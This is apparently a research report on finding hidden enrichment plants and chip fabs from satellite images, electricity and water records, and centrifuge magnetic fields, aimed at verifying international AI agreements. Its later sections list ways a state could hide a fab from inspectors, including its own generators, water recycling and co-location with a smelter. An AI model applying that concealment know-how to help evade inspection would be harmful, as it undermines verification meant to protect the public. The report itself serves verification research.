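On the day the enrichment plant became public knowledge, independent analysts could not tell exactly where it was. The Institute for Science and International Security knew it was near Qom and searched commercial satellite images. Its *Satellite Imagery of Two Possible Sites of the Qom Enrichment Facility* (2009) shows two tunnel sites inside military compounds, both 30 to 40 kilometres from the city.

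Western governments knew more but also needed time to identify the site's purpose. The American government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* states that Iran had been building there for several years, but that only information from earlier in 2009 had made the United States more confident that the site was for enrichment. Albright and colleagues note that the plant's original role in Iran's weapons programme remained unknown until Israel seized the archive in 2018.

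Satellites can be useful for searching. In 2021 Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen used a Chinese state television clip to find a missile training area where inflatable domes covered new silos under construction. Korda and other researchers then looked for the same domes elsewhere and within a month found three fields with room for 320 silos. The domes were large, unusual and visible from above, whereas Fordow had nothing as distinctive.

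### Kangson

The Kangson plant stands beside a town near Pyongyang, a kilometre from a main road. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) cites an American intelligence source who said that the United States noticed construction there in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010. An image from April 2002 already showed the main hall being built.

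In 2018, press reports revealed that American intelligence called a secret North Korean enrichment site Kangson. Jeffrey Lewis and his team of outside researchers knew that this was an old name for the town of Chollima, so they found the site by checking the large buildings around the town. State media had shown North Korea's leaders visiting every large facility in the area except one. That facility's roof was also free of snow in eight winter images, while nearby roofs were white.

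The bare roof fits a centrifuge plant. A later estimate puts 3,936 centrifuges in the building. At 200 watts each they would give off 790 kilowatts, or about 130 watts for each square metre of roof. Ten centimetres of fresh snow weighs around 10 kilograms per square metre, and melting it takes 3.3 megajoules. If all the heat went into the snow, that would take

3.3 million / 130 ≈ 25,000 seconds

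or seven hours. If only a tenth did, it would still take about three days. But any heated workshop with a poorly insulated roof could do the same, and Lewis told The Diplomat that his team could not say whether the building was an enrichment plant.

Two years later, 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) concluded from similar images that Kangson was probably a workshop for centrifuge parts. It found no air-conditioning units like those visible at North Korea's known plant at Yongbyon, and it found signs of a heavy upper floor, which would be unusual in a centrifuge hall. A working plant should have needed 40 to 60 transfers of uranium hexafluoride cylinders a year, but governments watching the site had reported none.

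This careful analysis was probably wrong. North Korea published photographs of a centrifuge hall in September 2024, and Lewis and his colleague Sam Lair matched them to Kangson. In 2026 the IAEA reported signs that enrichment had begun in an annex there that January, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The same report describes centrifuges on both floors of a new building at Yongbyon, which weakens the argument about the upper floor. No inspector has been to North Korea since 2009, so nobody outside the country has checked Kangson on the ground.

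### A hall 95 metres long

Analysts recognised the new Yongbyon building much faster. Excavation began in mid-December 2024, according to CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026). Less than six months later, on 9 June 2025, the IAEA's director general told its board that the building's dimensions and features resembled Kangson's.

*A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) explains why the size was such a strong clue. The central hall is about 95 metres long, close to the 93 metres of both the first two halls at Yongbyon and the original halls at Kahuta in Pakistan. A. Q. Khan, who ran Kahuta, helped North Korea set up its enrichment programme in the 1990s, and the layout seems to have come with the centrifuges.

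The hall length narrowed the possibilities but did not prove what the building was for. CSIS still called it a suspected plant in April 2026, even after finding cooling units, generators and a power line in the images. It cited Kumch'ang-ni, a North Korean underground site that the United States suspected of being nuclear until American inspectors found empty tunnels there in 1999. The IAEA reached its own conclusion by comparing images of the construction with state media photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit in June 2026.

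Outdoor construction at an enrichment plant can take only weeks, compared with about a year for a fab. Work on another extension at Yongbyon began in mid-September 2026, and the exterior was finished by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

Chip companies also repeat their designs. TSMC is copying Fab 18 in Arizona, and the Guanlan plants share a style, so an analyst who knows one company's fabs could probably recognise the next. This works only while builders reuse the design, and a state hiding a fab could change the outer walls and yard layout without changing the process inside.

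### Fab features ranked

The table ranks the features by how strongly each indicates a fab, listing the more visible first when they are about equal. The ratings are judgements based on the cases and calculations above.

| Rank | Feature | Visible? | Distinctive? | Also found at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perforated cleanroom floor | Barely, and only before the roof goes on | High | Memory-chip and display factories |
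| 2 | Gas plants beside one very large building | Easily | Medium | Display factories, steelworks |
| 3 | Large wastewater works | Easily | Medium | Paper mills, chemical plants |
| 4 | Many exhaust stacks on the roof | In sharp images | Medium | Chemical and drug factories |
| 5 | Tall, wide building with few windows | Easily | Low to medium | Warehouses, aircraft plants |
| 6 | Cooling towers | Easily | Low | Data centres, power stations |
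| 7 | Substation and power lines | Easily | Low | Any heavy user of electricity |
| 8 | Excavation and steel frame | Easily, for months | Low | Any large building |
| 9 | Lorries and full car parks | In sharp images | Low | Most large workplaces |
| 10 | Warm roof | Poorly | Low | Any heated building |

Features 2 to 6 together would be strong evidence of a chip or display factory. They would not show whether the factory made leading-edge logic, because memory fabs have nearly all the same equipment outside and the EUV scanners are indoors. Even a good combination of features can produce many false leads in a wide search. If a country had 10,000 large industrial buildings and a screening program wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to investigate about 100 ordinary factories to find one secret fab.

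A small fab would be harder to pick out. Its 30,000 square metres of floor, spread over four levels, would cover about 7,500 square metres of ground, not much more than the 5,980 that CSIS gives for Kangson's main building. Its 6 to 31 megawatts of heat would need at most three Omaha-size fans, and tankers could deliver its nitrogen. The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* suggests that a state could put a secret nuclear plant inside an existing refinery or mill, though ordinary workers there might notice and talk. A small fab inside a chemical works would have similar cover, because the works would already have tanks, stacks and cooling towers.

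## What electricity and water records can reveal

A fab hidden inside a chemical works would still need electricity and water, and the utilities would keep records of both. An inspector with full access to those records could probably narrow the possible sites for a full-size fab in a large country to about ten. For a fab of minimum size, there could be hundreds of possible sites, and Habib's centrifuge plant could not be picked out from some 100,000 ordinary customers. A foreign government would see few of the records without the host country's help.

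### Who holds the records

Grid operators run the high-voltage lines and usually meter large customers at least hourly, while power companies send the bills. City water departments measure deliveries, and sewage authorities limit and sample what factories discharge. Statistics offices also hold data on individual plants. For example, factories in the German state of Thuringia use the Thüringer Landesamt für Statistik's yearly survey form, *Jahreserhebung über die Energieverwendung im Verarbeitenden Gewerbe*, to report how much electricity they bought and generated.

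| Record | Holder | Without the host's help | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of lines and substations | Grid operator | Visible from outside | Exact ratings |
| Electricity meter readings | Grid operator, power company | Only through spies, hacking or a leak | Full history, plus new sealed meters |
| Yearly electricity use of each plant | Statistics office | Regional totals at best | Individual returns |
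| Water deliveries | City water department | Sometimes public | Full history |
| Wastewater limits and samples | Sewage authority, environmental regulator | Public in some countries | Fresh samples from the site |

A site's power lines and substations show roughly the most electricity it could draw. Engineers usually install a spare transformer to keep the power on if one fails, and many sites never use all the capacity they order. At the Arizona fab, APS planned for 200 megawatts, well above the expected average of 119.

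Wasil and colleagues suggest two ways to get better data: stealing it from the grid operator, or placing devices that measure the grid directly. The second is physically easy. If one 230-kilovolt line carried the fab's whole supply, the current in each wire would be about

I = 119 MW / (√3 × 230 kV) ≈ 300 A

If the wires were 6 metres apart, the magnetic field 20 metres away would be about 1.6 microtesla, which a hand-held meter could detect. But someone would have to take the meter to the line, and most large sites have more than one line.

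Open countries publish much more. NIST's forecasts of the Arizona fabs' daily electricity and water use are public. *Infrastructure Insights*, from the American data vendor Yes Energy, lists more than 100 planned manufacturing projects and 400 data centres, with the owner, location and connecting utility of each. A secret fab would probably not appear there under its own name, but the list would help an analyst rule out ordinary sites.

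A cooperating host state could still hand over forged readings. Inspectors could check them against data for the whole grid, because the electricity generated must equal what customers use plus exports and losses. Whether a fab missing from the records would show up depends on the size of the area checked. Factories in Saxony, the German state with the chip cluster around Dresden, bought 9,532 GWh from domestic suppliers in 2023, according to Statistik Sachsen. A fab averaging 119 megawatts uses 1,042 GWh a year, which is 11% of that total and nearly four times the change in the total from 2022 to 2023.

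The same fab would not stand out in national electricity figures. Germany generated 477.7 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, according to *Developments in the Electricity and Gas Markets* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the national grid regulator. The fab would account for 0.2% of that, much less than the grid loses as heat in its wires.

### How many sites resemble a fab

Any search of the records works as a filter. If a country has N ordinary sites and a share f of them pass every test, the analysts get N × f false alarms. If one secret fab also passes, the chance that any given site on the list is the fab is

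p = 1 / (1 + N·f)

The first test is power. In the United States, the number of sites that average over 100 megawatts has to come from totals, because utilities rarely publish what one customer uses. Pew Research Center (2025) reports an International Energy Agency estimate that American data centres used 183 TWh in 2024, an average of about 21,000 megawatts. American industry buys roughly 1,000 TWh a year, or 114,000 megawatts. Suppose that half of the data-centre load and a quarter of the industrial load is at sites averaging over 100 megawatts, and that these sites average 200. Then

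N = (0.5 × 21,000 + 0.25 × 114,000) / 200 ≈ 195

Other reasonable assumptions give between 100 and 400. *Characterizing Large Loads* (Fitzmaurice, Tacke and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report, lists aluminium smelters, steel mills and large hydrogen plants as typical loads of 100 to 999 megawatts.

The next table adds the other tests one at a time. The numbers after the first row are judgements about which industries would pass.

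| Tests passed | Data centres | Factories and mines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over 100 MW | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Also takes in over 4,000 m³ of water a day | 15 | 90 | 105 |
| Also draws power steadily day and night | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Also discharges fluoride | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The water threshold would include the first Arizona fab even if the fab recycled 95% of its wastewater. It excludes many data centres, since newer ones often cool their chips with air or a sealed loop of liquid. The steady-load test excludes most steel mills that melt scrap, because their furnaces draw power in bursts. The fluoride test then excludes nearly everything except aluminium smelters, makers of fluorine chemicals, stainless steel works and chip factories.

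Perhaps half of the last ten would be publicly known chip factories. That leaves five false alarms plus the secret fab, so each site has a one-in-six chance of being the fab, and five or six inspections would identify it. These estimates could easily be wrong enough that the number of false alarms is 3 or 30, but even 30 would be manageable.

Multiplying the pass rates of the four tests would greatly overstate how well the filter works, because large industrial sites tend to use a lot of everything. For example, a chemical plant that passes the power test is likely to pass the water test too.

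The number of large sites is also growing. Investor-owned American utilities are preparing to connect at least 39,000 megawatts of new large loads, according to Construction Owners' *Utilities Prepare for 39 GW Data Center Load* (2026). At 200 megawatts each, these would double the number of sites in the first row of the table. Most are probably data centres, which the fluoride test would exclude.

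Sampling for fluoride might not require access to the site. Treatment with calcium typically leaves 10 to 20 milligrams of fluoride in each litre of wastewater. At 15 milligrams a litre, the Arizona fab would discharge 216 kilograms of fluoride a day without recycling. In a city sewage works that treats 500,000 cubic metres a day, this would add about 0.4 milligrams a litre, which would be noticeable against the 0.7 milligrams a litre that many American cities put in their drinking water. Sampling individual sewers could then locate the source.

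### Smaller loads

The list gets longer quickly as the load gets smaller. A common pattern in the sizes of things such as firms and cities is that halving the threshold doubles the number above it. If electricity customers follow it, and 200 sites exceed 100 megawatts, the numbers are:

| Plant | Load (MW) | Sites drawing at least as much |
|---|---|---|
| First Arizona fab | 119 | 170 |
| Smallest fab, high estimate | 31 | 650 |
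| Smallest fab, low estimate | 6 | 3,300 |
| Fordow | 1 | 20,000 |
| Habib's plant | 0.2 | 100,000 |

For the smallest fab, the water test would rule out few factories, so most of the exclusions would have to come from the other two tests. If one site in ten passed all three tests, 65 to 330 would remain. Inspecting that many would take a lot of work, but the IAEA already monitors hundreds of nuclear sites.

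German grid operators keep lists of customers that receive a discount on grid fees, which would help in looking for a secret fab. A site can get the discount if it uses more than 10 GWh a year and its yearly consumption equals at least 7,000 hours at its peak load, a load factor of 80%. The industry federation BDI's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für einen Zuschuss zu den Übertragungsnetzkosten* (2025) puts the number of companies that could lose the discount at several hundred. Even a 6-megawatt fab would use 53 GWh a year, so it would qualify if its load were steady enough. BS Netz (2025), the grid operator in Braunschweig, publishes its list but identifies customers only by metering-point codes, and a secret fab could stay off the list by not applying for the discount.

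Bundesnetzagentur's *Eckpunkte zur Fortentwicklung der Industrienetzentgelte im Elektrizitätsbereich* (2024) proposed phasing out the grid-fee discount for constant demand from 2026, because constant demand no longer helps a grid with a lot of wind and solar power. The regulator wants to reward factories that use more electricity when it is cheap and less when it is expensive. A fab can't stop a three-month process when wind power falls, so its steady load might become easier to recognise as other factories become more flexible.

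Habib's plant would use 1.75 GWh a year and Fordow, at 1 megawatt, would use about 8.8 GWh, so neither would reach the German threshold. Habib's plant would average about 200 kilowatts, around the same as a large supermarket, which uses most of its power for refrigerators that run all night. The other tests don't help, because the centrifuge plant needs little water and doesn't regularly discharge fluoride. Even if a steady-load test removed nine sites in ten, 10,000 sites would remain.

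### The Urals control room

In the 1950s, American intelligence officers worked out how much power a Soviet enrichment plant used without Soviet help. Henry Lowenhaupt of the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division had wanted that figure for years, and in *Mission to Birch Woods* he recalls hoping that aerial photographs would show a plant's use of electricity and cooling water. One early plan was to fly a bomber from Iran across the Urals and ditch it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, refused permission in December 1949.

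*The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes how the breakthrough came from a magazine photograph. In August 1958 Lowenhaupt's colleague Charles Reeves brought in a picture from *Ogonëk*, a Soviet illustrated weekly, of the control room of the Urals power grid in Sverdlovsk. A large wall diagram in the room showed power stations, lines and substations, but censors had taped over the names and meters. The grid supplied a gaseous diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, a plutonium complex at Kyshtym and a closed site near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose the CIA didn't know.

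Reeves had once controlled the flow of power around Boston from a similar room. He first recognised the Kama hydroelectric station, because the lines leaving one long board matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Other Soviet publications mentioned two lines from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, which let him identify the next board. The numbers of dots on two more boards matched the numbers of turbines, five and eight, that British visitors had seen at stations in the region in 1957.

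The photograph did not show the power lines into Verkh Neyvinsk, so Reeves looked for them in other sources. A Soviet anniversary book gave the length of a line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and found that it ended at Verkh Neyvinsk, not Sverdlovsk. He checked his map against press reports, interviews with returned prisoners of war and pictures from camera balloons that had drifted over the Urals. By his own count, he used 103 Soviet newspaper and journal references.

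In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the diffusion plant received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%, through ten high-voltage lines. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant three months later, and the images showed that the estimate was only about 10% too high.

The method worked because the plant used such a large share of the grid's power. *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, a July 1961 report by the US government's National Photographic Interpretation Center, estimates that the region had 6,500 megawatts of generating capacity. A load of 1,000 megawatts needs its own power stations and lines, which the Soviet press could hardly avoid mentioning. Habib's plant would have needed one part in 32,500 of the region's capacity.

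The CIA could not always work out a site's purpose from its electrical load. Reeves found that the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 megawatts, but that figure was not enough to show that the Soviet Union was making and storing nuclear weapons there. The CIA already suspected all three sites, so Reeves never had to search the whole grid for an unknown plant.

### How centrifuges ended the method

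Even for diffusion plants, analysts could estimate output only roughly from the electricity supply. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes a 1965 American intelligence estimate that was reasonably accurate about the plants' power but very uncertain about their efficiency. With 1,000 megawatts, a plant would produce 3.65 million SWU a year at 2,400 kWh per SWU, but only 2.4 million at 3,600 kWh per SWU.

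Centrifuges made the problem much worse. The Soviet Union had started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 at Novouralsk, the closed city that the CIA called Verkh Neyvinsk, and it was already running while Reeves was calculating the site's power supply. In July 1964 another American estimate judged significant centrifuge production unlikely because the diffusion complex was so large. By the end of that year, according to Bukharin, a full industrial centrifuge plant was operating at Novouralsk.

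According to the National Security Archive, US policymakers recognised around the start of 1960 that centrifuges could help nuclear weapons spread. In Time's *Atoms at Retail*, a German centrifuge researcher, Professor Groth, said that existing centrifuges needed a tenth as much electricity as diffusion equipment of the same capacity.

On Groth's figure, the uncertainty in Reeves's estimate could have hidden an entire second plant. The margin of 15% was 150 megawatts. Centrifuges using that much would have produced

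0.15 × 10 = 1.5

times as much enrichment as the whole diffusion plant. A modern machine at 50 kWh per SWU would produce more than seven times as much.

Bukharin notes elsewhere that all four of Russia's enrichment complexes began with gaseous diffusion and later changed technology. An analyst who estimated their output from their old power lines would therefore have based the estimate on equipment that was no longer there.

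### Magnetic fields from centrifuge motors

Habib looked for a signal that depended on the kind of machine instead of the amount of power. A P-2 rotor turns about 1,000 times a second. If its motor has eight poles for each phase of the supply, the current has to alternate at

f = 1,000 × 8 / 2 = 4,000 Hz

which is far above the 50 or 60 Hz of the grid. The windings act as a small magnet whose field reverses at that frequency. At distances of up to a few kilometres, the strength of the field from N motors is

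B = μ₀·n·m·√N / (2πR³)

where μ₀ is the magnetic constant, n the number of turns of wire in a coil (1,000), m the motor's magnetic moment per turn (0.002 ampere square metres) and R the distance. The square root appears because the motors are out of step, so their fields partly cancel. Habib tested the R³ term on a computer fan and found that the field fell as the power 2.9.

For 1,000 centrifuges, the magnetic field is 12 picotesla at 100 metres and 8,000 times weaker at 2 kilometres, or 1.5 femtotesla (thousandths of a picotesla). Natural noise at these frequencies comes mainly from lightning, some of it thousands of kilometres away. Using noise measurements from California and Colorado, Habib estimated that a filtered detector could pick up signals of 1.3 to 13 femtotesla.

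| Centrifuges | No casing | 10 mm aluminium casing | 50 mm aluminium casing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 650 m–1.4 km | 40–100 m | Under 10 m |
| 1,000 | 1–2.1 km | 70–150 m | Under 10 m |
| 10,000 | 1.4–3.1 km | 100–220 m | Under 10 m |

Habib's summary gives a distance of 0.5 to 3 kilometres for 1,000 unshielded machines, which is a wider range than in his table. Ten times as many machines would increase the distance by less than half, because it grows with the sixth root of their number.

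Aluminium blocks the field because the field drives currents in the metal that oppose it. At 4,000 Hz the field falls to 37% of its strength with every 1.25 millimetres of metal, so a 10-millimetre casing lets through about a three-thousandth of it. Soil is much less effective. Habib found that a plant would have to be under 30 to 40 metres of wet soil before the ground weakened the field much.

The method could help check a suspect building but not search a country. With a range of 1 kilometre, each measurement covers about 3 square kilometres, so covering Iran would take more than 500,000 measurements. With a 10-millimetre casing and a range of 150 metres, it would take more than 20 million.

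Habib also tried to detect a motor through the power line, because the frequency converters that feed the motors might leak some of their output back into the supply. He connected a converter and a 400 Hz motor of just under one horsepower to a laboratory supply and measured the line about 60 centimetres away. He found no peak at 400 Hz. The noise increased across all the frequencies he examined, doubling in some bands, but converters in lifts and air conditioners could cause the same increase. The test used one small motor, so it does not rule out a detectable signal from 1,000 machines running at the same speed.

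### Are Scher and Thiergart's doubts about power right for fabs?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that electricity use is a poor way to find secret data centres, mainly because a state could train an AI system on many small groups of chips in different places. A group of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and some 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts.

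A fab is much harder to split across small sites than a data centre. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each use about as much power as one with 100,000. Twenty small fabs would each need one of every tool, and at a fixed load of 5 to 30 megawatts each, they would draw 100 to 600 megawatts in total before making many wafers. But a state that wanted only 100,000 chips would need just one minimum-size fab, which could draw as little power as one of the 5,000-chip data centres. If 6 megawatts is too little to notice at the data centre, the same is true at the fab.

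Scher and Thiergart also expect the problem to get worse, because chips' computing per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. After five years at that rate, a group that now needs 6 megawatts could do the same work with less than 0.6 megawatts. A fab's electricity use would not fall in the same way, even though a state would need fewer of the better chips, because most of a small fab's electricity goes to keeping its air clean and its tools ready. TSMC's newer processes also use more electricity per wafer than its older ones.

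The United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A similar reactor could power a hidden data centre or a fab without a grid connection.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the point of manufacture, and count fewer than 20 relevant fabs. Electricity records are much more useful at known fabs, since nobody has to pick them out from other factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes electricity monitoring among the ways to verify that a fab has shut down. A drop from 119 megawatts to 1 would be convincing, but after a drop to 20 inspectors would have to look inside, because an owner might need that much to maintain an idle cleanroom and a small production line could use the same amount.

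### Making the records less useful

A state could keep a fab out of the records in several ways, but most of them leave evidence somewhere else.

| Measure | What it hides | New traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired generators on site | Electricity purchases | Gas deliveries, hot exhaust |
| Recycling 95% of the wastewater | Three-quarters of the water intake and most of the discharge | Lorries carrying salt and sludge, extra electricity use |
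| A shared industrial site | The fab's separate bills | Less product for the electricity used, more people who might talk |

If gas generators with an efficiency of 50% supplied the Arizona fab, they would burn 238 megawatts of gas, or about 570,000 cubic metres a day. This is 14 times as much gas as the fab would otherwise burn, and delivering it would require a large pipeline. The gas company would then have a record of the fab's consumption instead of the electricity company. A site with its own generation can also attract more attention from the grid operator. Fitzmaurice and colleagues note that in Texas the threshold for a large load is 75 megawatts for a stand-alone site and 20 megawatts for one beside a generator.

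Putting the fab inside a power station would avoid the pipeline, since the station already receives fuel. Wasil and colleagues list this as a way to hide a data centre. The station would then send less electricity to the grid than its fuel use implied. A full-size fab would take 12% of a 1,000-megawatt station's output, which an analyst with good fuel records might notice. A 10-megawatt fab would take 1%, which is less than the normal variation in a station's efficiency.

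Recycling weakens the water test, but cooling still evaporates water. The operator could take that water from a lake or a well instead of the city supply. Soviet planners did something similar in 1945, when they moved their first plutonium complex to a lakeside partly because steam from cooling towers would have revealed it. According to Bukharin, when the objection was raised that pilots could use the lake as a landmark, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, replied that the area had many similar lakes.

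If a fab stopped discharging wastewater, its fluoride would end up as sludge. The exhaust gases alone would produce nearly 150 tonnes a year. A waste contractor would have to haul the sludge away unless the operator buried it on site.

A small fab is best hidden on a site it shares with another large industrial plant. For example, an aluminium smelter that draws 300 megawatts and uses 14 kWh per kilogram of metal should make about 188,000 tonnes a year. If the owner diverted 10 megawatts to a fab, output would fall by about 6,000 tonnes, or 3%, which the owner could blame on old equipment. Aluminium smelters also release fluoride, so its presence would not point to a fab.

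Habib's plant needs hardly any of this effort. A diesel generator could supply its 200 kilowatts by burning about 1,300 litres of fuel a day, so one 30,000-litre tanker would last three weeks.
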